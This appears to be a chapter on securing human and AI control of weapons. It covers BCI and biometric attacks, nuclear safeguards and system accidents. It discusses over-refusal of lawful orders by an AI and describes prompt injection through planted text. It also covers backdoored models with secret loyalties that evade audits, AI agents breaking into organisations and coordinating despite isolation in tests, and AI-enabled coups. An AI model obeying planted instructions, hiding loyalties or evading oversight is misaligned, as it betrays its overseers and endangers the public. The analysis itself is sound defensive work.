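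People may follow an AI's advice because refusing it could get them into trouble. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm. A supervisor who approves a wrong target can blame the software, but one who rejects a real attacker has to explain why they overruled a system that reported 94% confidence. Dobos and colleagues describe a related danger, "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine to avoid feeling guilty. An assessor can ask what happened to the last ten people who refused, and whether only those who refused had to justify their decision in writing. If so, the simplest correction is to require the same short explanation for approvals and refusals.

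## Keeping the link out of the wrong hands

Requiring a human decision doesn't help if an unauthorized person makes it or an authorized person abuses their position. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and this one worked as designed when it stopped the captain from getting back in.

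Designers of a control link can make a similar mistake by thinking of misuse only as a break-in. *Authentication* establishes who is giving a command, while authorisation establishes whether that person or system may give it now. The table shows how authentication applies to four kinds of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Example with the vehicle | What authentication achieves |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider takes over the link | An enemy sends commands in the soldier's place | Blocks them, unless the enemy can steal or forge the soldier's credentials |
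| An outsider deceives or coerces the controller | An enemy sends the soldier false orders, sets up a decoy or threatens the soldier | Exposes false orders, but not decoys or threats |
| An authorised person acts without authority | The soldier shoots at a personal enemy | Nothing, because the soldier's identity is genuine |
| A leader uses lawful control for unlawful ends | A president sends the vehicles against parliament | Nothing, because the order is genuine |

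### Attacks on brain implants

*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how attackers could reach the implant of a hypothetical typical patient. An attacker might have physical access, connect directly through something like a paired phone, share a local network with the implant, or work from anywhere over the internet. Depending on the device, they could steal data, change settings, install a malicious update or cause unwanted movement. Some of the weaknesses are real. In a 2020 comparison it cites, none of seven earlier implants and designs encrypted its data. Older medical devices also often treat anyone who can connect as authorised.

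The team makes five main recommendations:

- Manufacturers should be able to update the software without surgery. The device should check that nobody has altered an update, and return to a working version if the update fails.
- People should log in with only the access they need, and should need a separate login to change settings.
- Patients should be able to switch off the wireless connection and remove devices they no longer trust.
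- The implant should encrypt data that it sends or receives.
- Manufacturers should train the decoding software to withstand inputs designed to fool it. If the device detects such an input, it should stop and ask the patient what to do.

The analysis leaves out military uses, and some of its advice doesn't apply to them. The typical patient mostly has to fear unskilled opportunists, whereas a soldier may face a foreign intelligence service. A medical implant needs a connection only now and then, but the example vehicle needs one throughout its mission. An enemy who captures the soldier or finds a headset also has physical access, which Schroder and colleagues worry little about because the device is inside someone's head. They would make encryption of stored data optional if the device has no physical port.

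Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the phrase "brain hacking" because in these attacks the attacker breaks into a connected device, not the brain. Engineers already know a lot about protecting connected devices, which is mildly reassuring. But an attack could still be serious on a battlefield, where an army might lose its uncrewed systems or see an enemy take them over.

Security assessments for medical devices can also leave out the people most at risk from a weapon. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) surveys attacks on every stage from the brain signal to the application, and defines safety as the physical safety of the user. That definition is reasonable for a patient, but the user of an armed vehicle may be kilometres away from the person its gun hits.

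Their survey includes attacks that need no access to the device, in which the attacker shows the user something chosen to produce a particular brain response. These attacks matter most for the reactive version of the vehicle, which fires when the soldier's brain recognises a target. An enemy could place a convincing decoy among civilians, and the soldier's response to it could make the vehicle fire. The signal would come from the right person through an intact device, so neither encryption nor authentication would stop the shot.

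### Whether a captured soldier's weapon is useless to the enemy

Koecke contrasted the vehicle, which needs its own soldier's brain, with a rifle, which any captor can fire, to make a legal argument. For security, the contrast holds only if the enemy can't coerce the soldier, refit the decoder or forge the signal. The enemy could also capture the vehicle, unbolt its machine gun and fire it by hand.

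A captor's simplest method is to threaten the soldier, or another prisoner, until the soldier gives the command. The active interface leaves the soldier some room to resist, because a captor can press a prisoner's finger against a sensor but can't physically force the prisoner to imagine pressing a button. The soldier could silently refuse and blame the decoder, but that excuse would soon stop being believable. If the decoder normally detects 95% of real commands, the chance that it misses three in a row is only 1 in 8,000.

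A captured soldier may find it harder to resist with a reactive interface, because they don't choose to produce the signal. They could close their eyes or look away, but the captor would notice. It is uncertain whether threats could turn the response against the soldier's own side, because the response also depends on what the soldier is trying to spot.

Refitting the decoder to another person takes more work, about six hours for NeuroDoctrine's headband, according to its founder. An implant would be a bigger obstacle, because the new operator would need a compatible one. Security also depends heavily on who may change the settings, one of the weak points Schroder and colleagues identify. If the vehicle accepts a new decoder only with approval from headquarters, the enemy gains little by capturing the equipment. But brain signals drift, so soldiers may need to recalibrate in the field, and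 a captor might be able to do the same.

The enemy might also forge the signal. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, points out that a forged signal only has to reproduce the features that the system reads, even if it isn't biologically authentic. According to *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), nobody can yet synthesise a particular person's EEG from scratch in realistic detail, so an attacker would probably need an existing recording. Armies therefore have to guard such recordings closely, including any logs they keep for accident investigators, which could clear a soldier of blame but might also help an attacker forge that soldier's signal.

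Koecke is probably right that an enemy would need longer to take over a brain link than a rifle. The delay could give headquarters time to notice that the soldier is missing and cancel the link. But an ordinary remote control with a password provides a similar delay, so this is a weak reason to choose brain control.

### Recognising people by their brain signals

The vehicle could use the brain signal to check who is wearing the headset. During enrolment, the software stores a profile of the user's signals, called a template, and later compares new recordings with it. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) tested this in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* on EEG recordings of 345 people memorising words, from 6,007 sessions with three types of headset.

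The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine users. The reported rate was 6.7% one day after enrolment and 14.3% after a year. At 6.7%, about one impostor in 15 gets in. If the vehicle rechecked the soldier's identity every minute at that setting, it would also wrongly lock them out about 32 times in an eight-hour watch (480 × 0.067), or about 69 times at the one-year rate.

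A stricter threshold would admit fewer impostors but lock the soldier out more often. At the level of security that international biometric standards require, the system rejected too many genuine users. Using four seconds of signal instead of one cut the error rate by about 40%, and Fallahi and his co-authors expect further gains from more training data. But they also list stress, noise and small sensor shifts among the factors that can worsen recognition, and a soldier in combat would face all three.

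The impostors in this test also made no attempt to cheat and presented their own brain signals. Fallahi and colleagues justify this by noting that nobody can watch another person's EEG the way a bystander might watch someone type a password. That reasoning does not apply to an attacker who has stolen a recording of the person's EEG.

Security engineers usually treat a stolen biometric as a permanent loss, because a soldier can't replace a fingerprint the way they could replace a leaked password. Fallahi and colleagues think brain signals are an exception, because the response depends on what the person is looking at. The system's operator could change the picture or word that prompts the response to get a new template. *Cancellable Template Design for Privacy-Preserving EEG Biometric Authentication Systems* (2022) proposed storing only a transformed version of the signal that nobody can convert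 back. If that version leaks, the operator applies a different transformation. The method had an equal error rate of 8.58% on a public dataset.

Both methods replace the template, but the brain stays the same, so if a thief has the original recording, it will probably still match under a new transformation. A new prompt should help more if the brain responds to it differently enough. But it might not stop attackers who start with a recording of another person, a case that *Adversarial Vulnerabilities* considers. Combining the brain signal with a physical key that headquarters can cancel would be safer. Even perfect identification would show only who is wearing the headset, not whether someone is forcing them to use it.

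### Stealing or corrupting an AI controller

Someone can steal an AI model by copying it, so its owner may not notice the theft as they would a missing rifle. The thief can then put the model in other weapons, and test the copy without time pressure to find scenes that the army's own vehicles would misread. The copy doesn't give the thief control of those vehicles, which still require valid credentials.

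An outsider can also deceive an AI with hidden instructions. A language model may treat a sentence in a document or on a web page as an order from its operator. An AI agent that reads reports and exchanges messages with headquarters is much more exposed to this than an image classifier that can only output "fire" or "hold". The classifier doesn't take orders from text, though a decoy can still fool it. Checking the sender's identity only partly protects the agent, because an honest officer may forward a report in which someone else has planted an instruction.

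Someone involved in training the model could also give it a concealed loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to serve a particular person. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question the first test models of this kind seldom detected the loyalty, but that checks of the training data were more reliable.

Corrupting a single AI model may give an attacker control of every vehicle that uses it, whereas recruiting a soldier as a traitor gains only one soldier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyber-attack on an automated army would be especially attractive because it could give the attacker control of the army as well as depriving the owner of it. It lists foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the systems, and politicians already in office as possible attackers.

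### Armies that cannot refuse

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out and that they had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted within hours to lift martial law. Yoon was the lawful commander-in-chief, so no system of passwords or codes would have rejected his orders.

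Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this kind of protection. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems do their work, the plotter no longer needs their consent. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

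*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example of exclusive access, in which an executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers use the company's newest system for their own ends. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to governments that aren't planning a coup. Leaders can't antagonise their security forces too much, or badly mistreat the population those forces come from, because the forces might overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Automation weakens that restraint even if nobody intends it to.

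A plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose each participant has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 99.3% with 1,000 participants and about 5% with ten. Real conspirators influence one another, so the chances aren't independent, but a smaller plot is still less likely to be exposed.

No country yet has an army that could take its capital without soldiers, so this is a forecast. History supports it, but there are several objections.

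People often obey orders, so human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him and sent the army in anyway, and it killed hundreds of people or more. But a leader who can't be sure the army will obey has a reason to hesitate, and an obedient machine army would remove that reason.

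Armies will also need people for a long time to fuel, repair and load the machines. A commander would find it hard to fight a long civil war against these people's wishes. They offer less protection against a coup, which may succeed in a day if the plotters seize the right buildings. An assessor should therefore ask how much a commander could do before the machines needed human help, not what share of the army is automated.

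Rival forces might also use their own AI to resist. That is plausible if several institutions control separate systems, which is a good reason not to run a whole army from one model and one command centre. Separate control doesn't help if the same company supplied them all with a corrupted model.

Finally, the plotters would have to trust the AI to hand over power once it had won, because they would have pushed aside the people who could have checked it. This might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead, and then neither they nor the government might end up in control of the country.

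### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems in government and the armed forces should follow the law instead of serving individual leaders, and refuse to help with a coup. In the South Korean case, such a system would have refused to remove the lawmakers.

The AI has to recognise an order as unlawful, which can be difficult. It may know only what its commander tells it, and a commander could describe the lawmakers as terrorists or divide the operation into harmless-looking parts, such as closing a road, cutting a phone line and guarding a door. In a constitutional crisis, even judges may need months to decide who was acting lawfully.

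Refusing lawful orders is a problem too. Suppose an army's AI receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them unlawful. If it refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. Commanders would soon demand a way to override it, and anyone planning a coup would want to use the same override. The US government has raised a similar objection to Anthropic's restrictions.

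A narrower rule would work better, under which the AI could follow ordinary targeting rules in most situations but require outside confirmation before using force inside its own country, especially near a parliament, court or polling station. A judge or a representative of the legislature could give that confirmation. Lawful orders to use force in these situations are rare, so a delay would usually do little harm. The rule can rely partly on the vehicle's location, which is easier to establish than the commander's motives.

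A leader could still have the AI retrained to remove the rule. The rule therefore depends on the procedure for changing the model, which should require the agreement of several people who don't all answer to that leader. When the AI refuses an order, it should take no other action. An AI that could declare a government unlawful and act against it would itself be a threat, so the AI should always accept an order to stop.

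### Coded locks

Nuclear forces have spent decades trying to prevent unauthorised use of their weapons. One method is a coded lock, which American engineers call a permissive action link, that keeps a weapon disabled until someone enters a code stored elsewhere. In 1960 members of a US congressional committee visited allied bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. President Kennedy ordered locks for such weapons in 1962 so that the people who physically held them could not use them on their own.

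The method assumes that the holder can't bypass the lock or obtain the code, and that the organisation wants the lock to work. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who wrote about Perimeter, claimed that for years the Air Force set a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this. Britain has chosen not to put such locks on its submarine missiles and relies on its officers instead. The crew can fire without a code from outside, because the government might not survive to send one.

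Coded locks are the easiest of the nuclear methods to apply to an AI, because they don't depend on the controller's character. But the code must be kept where the AI can't reach it. AI agents have already broken into outside organisations during tests, so a code stored on a connected computer might not be safe.

### Two-person control

Under two-person control, a critical action requires two authorised people, each of whom knows enough to notice if the other does something wrong. After the Germanwings crash, many airlines adopted a simple version by requiring a second crew member in the cockpit whenever one pilot left.

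Suppose one officer in 10,000 would attempt an unauthorised launch. If officers' intentions were independent, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair would do so would be one in 100 million. The real chance is higher, because colleagues can persuade or intimidate each other. In 2014 the US Air Force suspended about 90 launch officers at a base in Montana during an investigation into cheating on proficiency tests. Cheating on a test is far less serious than launching a missile, but the case shows that launch officers do sometimes break rules together.

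Two copies of the same AI should not count as two people. They have the same training, the same blind spots and, if someone has corrupted the model, the same hidden loyalty. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of approving an unauthorised launch, and that when one copy approves, the other also approves 90% of the time. The chance that both approve is nine in 100,000, which is hardly lower than the chance for a single copy. It is 9,000 times the chance for two independent officers who are each as likely as the model to approve.

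A second copy of a model may catch some random errors, because copies don't always act alike. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face case, for example, stayed out of the attack. But the agents in that case also found a way to coordinate, although their testers had meant to isolate them. Two models from different companies would be more independent, though they may have learned from much of the same data.

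A person and an AI make a better pair, as long as the person doesn't just follow the AI's advice. Even two people may not be fully independent checks if both rely on the same AI summary. An assessor should therefore ask what information each of them has seen and who could have influenced it. The same question applies to two soldiers with brain interfaces. They decide separately, but if both headsets run the same decoder, one malicious update could forge both commands.

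### Screening the controller

Nuclear forces also screen the people who handle weapons, checking their health, finances and past behaviour, and continue to watch them for signs of trouble. This assumes that dangerous people usually give some warning and that doctors or colleagues will notice and report it. Screening can fail, as it did when the Germanwings co-pilot hid from his airline that doctors had declared him unfit for work.

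An AI is in some ways easier to examine than an officer, because testers can put it through the same crisis thousands of times with small changes. But it may behave well in every test and still have a concealed loyalty that only a particular situation brings out. It has no private life for colleagues to observe, and its maker can change its behaviour overnight with an update. Testers should screen each updated version as if it were a new person in the job, and also screen the data used to train it.

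### The person at the top

None of these methods restrains a leader who, like the American president, can order a launch alone. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer didn't need to know, removed him from the training and later discharged him.

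A country could extend two-person control to the top of its nuclear chain of command by requiring a second official to agree to a launch. This would slow down retaliation, and might make it impossible if an attack killed one of the two. These drawbacks are much smaller when no missiles are on their way and the country would be using nuclear weapons first, so the requirement is easiest to justify in that case.

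## Finding accidents that arise between systems

A weapon with a reliable controller and strict rules about who may use it can still be involved in an accident that no single fault explains. This happens when its behaviour combines with that of other systems, each of which may be working as its makers intended. An assessor who examines one weapon at a time will miss such accidents.

### Normal accidents

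Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it only meant that the system had sent the command to close. Other readings made the operators think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

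In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such disasters to two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. When interactions are complex, the parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see, so small faults can combine before anyone understands them. Tight coupling leaves no time to correct them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes spread slowly. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators can usually see what is wrong. Perrow expects a system with both properties to have an occasional serious accident, however careful its operators are. He calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

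Safety devices can themselves cause accidents, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. Engineers fitted metal plates inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety feature. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A training tape of a simulated attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch.

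Sagan also describes a safeguard against false alarms that could have caused one. American bombers patrolled over the early-warning base at Thule in Greenland so that their crews could tell whether a lost signal from the base meant an attack or a broken communications line. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it would have looked much like an attack on the base.

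Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that some organisations run such systems safely for years. They spent time on aircraft carriers and studied air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and encouraged everyone to report mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop the landings by reporting a problem.

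Perrow and Sagan start from accidents and near misses, while the Berkeley group starts from organisations with good records, so neither side can tell how often similar organisations have different outcomes. Carrier crews practise the dangerous part of their work every day, but nobody can practise a nuclear crisis with a real enemy. The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't settle the dispute, because by the rule of three, the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb are compatible with a constant risk of almost 4% a year.

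Ding (2024) looks at an earlier stage, when armed forces buy and develop their software. He compares four cases, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and finds that decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk. If he is right, those decisions may lead to an accident even when the crew is well trained and has a good safety culture.

### The Patriot shootdowns

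The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The battery's computer classified the plane as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer and, with about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

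Several safeguards should have prevented this.

| Safeguard | What it depended on | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | The aircraft's transponder | It had a fault, probably in its power supply |
| Procedure for aircraft without working IFF | The aircrew knowing about the fault | The cockpit probably gave no warning |
| Unencrypted IFF reply | Codes loaded at the battery | Nobody had loaded them |
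| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment | It was still on its way from the United States |
| Criteria for recognising a missile | A good match with Iraqi weapons | They covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them |

The safeguards were less independent than they look. The Ministry of Defence thought that poor contact with headquarters might also explain the missing codes, so one late shipment may have weakened two safeguards. The silent transponder also counted against the Tornado twice, because the computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile and the crew then checked by challenging the same transponder.

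Nothing stopped the engagement once the crew had fired. A pause before firing would probably have saved the plane, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

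On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and a Patriot hit the jet and killed its pilot. A press report in the AI Incident Database says the batteries' matching errors, together with a similar one at the command centre, made the operators "increasingly confident". The batteries' agreement was weak confirmation because systems of the same design can misread the same plane in the same way.

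Another article in the AI Incident Database describes the reverse kind of accident, in which an F-16 pilot fired on a friendly Patriot battery's radar after being warned that it had targeted him. Each side's equipment had presented the other's ordinary behaviour as a threat.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot crews rarely met a real target. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. American crews wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 targets they fired at. Like the Patriot crews, the brain decoder has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to detect a real command.

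Several of the faults were known. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, signals from friendly aircraft, jammers and airport radars produced false targets while Patriots were firing automatically, and units switched to manual firing. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that IFF had performed poorly in exercises but had never been properly repaired.

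Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had revealed the classification errors, but the crews' training never included this information. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Over 25 years, engineers had gradually automated the crew's work until operators who once controlled the system mainly supervised it, but their training still consisted largely of drills. Perrow's theory explains well how the faults combined, but an organisation that acted on its own test results could have removed some of them beforehand.

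### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash happened without any component breaking. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the American futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traces it to a large sale when traders were nervous. At 2:32 p.m. a fund started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts follow an index of large American companies. The fund set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

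High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume rose from 20,000 to 40,000 a minute, the program would sell 3,600 contracts a minute instead of 1,800, although no new buyer had arrived.

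The futures price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. People had 13 minutes between the start of the sale and the lowest price, but the danger was obvious only in the last few.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling as prices rose, until about 2:51, so the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, not by removing the seller.

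Safety devices contributed to a second crisis, in individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed the buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody expected to use. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

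In testimony about the crash, CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, noted that futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) also recommends short pauses with a coordinated restart. It concludes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The official account drew partly on the first version of this study, so the two aren't fully independent. Outsiders can't rerun the day to check because they don't have the code of the trading programs involved.

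### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In July a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, without testing whether the old function still worked. After that change, the old function no longer stopped sending orders once a customer's order had been filled.

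When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders for purchases and sales it had already completed. Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. Its staff had some chance to prevent this, because an internal system had sent 97 e-mails mentioning the old function, starting at about 8:01 a.m. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

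Senior staff soon saw an unusual position building up, but their monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits and couldn't block orders. Technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too. Knight had no rule for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, and the losses continued until it stopped sending orders.

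Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it had grown steadily, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Knight could have stopped without leaving its customers unable to trade, because the market had other brokers, but a battery under missile attack may not be able to stop safely.

Knight's accident is also simpler than the crash of 2010. The SEC points out that a second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server, so the case is better evidence about tight coupling than about unavoidable accidents. It also shows how a repair can spread a fault when people have to act before they understand what is wrong.

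### When two enemies both respond automatically

Suppose two armies face each other across a river, each with AI vehicles like the example vehicle. Both armies have instructed their vehicles to return fire. One vehicle shoots at a drone, and a vehicle on the other bank wrongly classifies the shots as an attack and fires back. The first side's vehicles correctly detect incoming fire and respond. After the initial mistake, every vehicle follows its instructions. A test of either army alone might never produce this exchange.

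Suppose both sides respond every two seconds and a human needs 60 seconds to understand what is happening and intervene. About 30 exchanges (60 ÷ 2) would take place before the human intervened. If the sides took turns instead of firing at the same time, with one response every two seconds, there would be about 30 responses in total, 15 from each side.

The result depends on the two times, whether every response provokes another, and whether the responses grow. The last column assumes each exchange is 10% larger than the one before.

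| Time per exchange | Time a human needs | Exchanges before the human acts | Size compared with the first shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 | About 17 times |
| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 | About 1.6 times |
| 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 | About 1.2 times |
| 2 seconds | 45 minutes | 1,350 | The ammunition runs out first |

If each response were 10% smaller than the last, the fighting would shrink to about 4% of its original size after 30 exchanges. Designers should therefore care at least as much about how strongly a system responds as about how fast. Two seconds is plausible for jamming or guns at close range. Missiles and aircraft take longer to arrive, which gives people more time. But sixty seconds may be too little. The Patriot crew had about that long to judge one aircraft and got it wrong, and Knight's staff, who faced no enemy, needed 45 minutes.

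There is little direct evidence. No publicly documented battle has escalated in this way between two automated forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but this was one game with human players. The market crash is a real case of programs triggering one another's actions, although their owners wanted to make money and had no reason to destroy each other.

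The remedy that worked in the market has no obvious counterpart between enemies. An exchange can halt all its traders at once and cancel trades afterwards. Nobody on a battlefield can halt both sides, and deaths can't be reversed. An army that pauses alone may lose its vehicles to one that doesn't. Hotlines allow leaders to talk, but a call takes far longer than 60 seconds to arrange. That leaves each side to build delays and limits into its own systems, preferably ones that the other side can recognise.

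Fast conventional fighting could also affect nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a country afraid of losing a conventional war within hours might automate its nuclear response, so that the enemy can't destroy its leadership first. A mistake among ground vehicles could then affect nuclear weapons through leaders' fears, even if no engineer had connected the two systems and no wiring diagram showed a link between them.

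### Looking for such accidents before use

An assessor can begin by listing every safeguard and what it needs to work, including sensors, power, software, communications, clocks and people. If anything appears twice, its failure could disable two safeguards at once. Assessors could have drawn up the table of the Tornado's safeguards before the war, and the silent transponder and the missing communications equipment would both have stood out.

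The next step is to estimate how often a fault would get past the safeguards. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes borrowing *event trees* from the nuclear power industry. The assessor starts with one fault, such as an AI that reports missiles that don't exist, and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the risk of that outcome. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree on a limit for accidental launches, such as a one-in-ten-million chance per year.

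Suppose an AI reports a nonexistent attack once in ten years, an automatic cross-check misses one in 100 of these false reports, and officers miss one in ten of those that get past it. The probability that a false warning reaches the leadership is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 per year. To meet the limit, the leaders would have to act on no more than one in 1,000 such warnings. If the officers see data from the same software as the cross-check, they might miss nine in ten instead. False warnings would then reach the leadership nine times as often, and the leaders could act on no more than one in 9,000.

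Nobody can confirm such small numbers by testing, since the rule of three would require about 30 million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan also acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational causes. Perrow would object more broadly that an event tree contains only the sequences someone has thought of. Few people at Knight would have included a branch in which a reused signal switched an abandoned function back on.

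Joint exercises can reveal some of the missing branches. They should include all the systems that will operate together, including those of allies and other services, and a realistic mix of traffic. The Army would have learned little about Iraq from an exercise in which half the radar tracks were enemy missiles, because there were thousands of friendly flights for each missile in Iraq. Testers have to use stand-ins for the enemy's systems and try several assumptions about how quickly and strongly those systems would respond. Somebody also needs the authority and money to fix the problems an exercise reveals, and nobody had that authority and money for the Patriot's IFF.

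Testers should then introduce faults without warning the crew. They could switch off a friendly aircraft's transponder in a simulator, give two batteries the same false track, or leave old software on one machine in eight. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews with such "unbriefed surprises". Tests should also run for as long as a real deployment. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because a tracking error grew the longer its computer ran.

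Testers cannot try every combination of faults. A system with 20 parts that can each fail in one way has 190 possible pairs of faults, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five. Testers can cover all the pairs and then concentrate on larger groups of parts that share a sensor, a power supply or a piece of software. For each fault, they should record how long people take to notice it, who is allowed to disconnect the system, and whether the first attempted repair makes things worse.

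*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends certification before the government awards a contract, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. That is also a good time to find shared parts, while replacing them is still cheap. But the buyer can't yet know every system the weapon will meet. Knight's accident grew out of changes in 2003, 2005 and 2012, and the Patriot's out of 25 years of upgrades, so assessors have to repeat the joint tests whenever the weapon, its software or the systems around it change.

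## Designing the safeguards between decision and effect

Once tests have shown how a control link goes wrong, the designer has to add a safeguard that stops the wrong command. But a weapon should always work when someone with authority orders it to and never work otherwise, which nuclear engineers call the *always/never* problem. The two requirements conflict because any part added to prevent unauthorized or accidental use can itself break when the weapon is needed.

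### Always against never

Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* how this conflict slowed safety work there. In the late 1950s Sandia's engineers wanted to add a switch to missile warheads that would close only when it sensed the conditions of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Later improvements met similar resistance, and in 1990 only half of the American stockpile had the safety design that Sandia had recommended more than 20 years earlier. In a 1996 safety manual, the Department of Defense still asked for advanced safety technology only where it was "consistent with cost and operational feasibility".

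The command system has the same bias. People often ask the historian Alex Wellerstein what checks would stop an American president from starting a nuclear war. In *The President and the Bomb* (2016), he replies that the question gets the system's logic backwards, because the system is meant to ensure that the president's order is carried out. AI could strengthen the bias. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that fear of missing a real attack may push states to automate faster and more widely.

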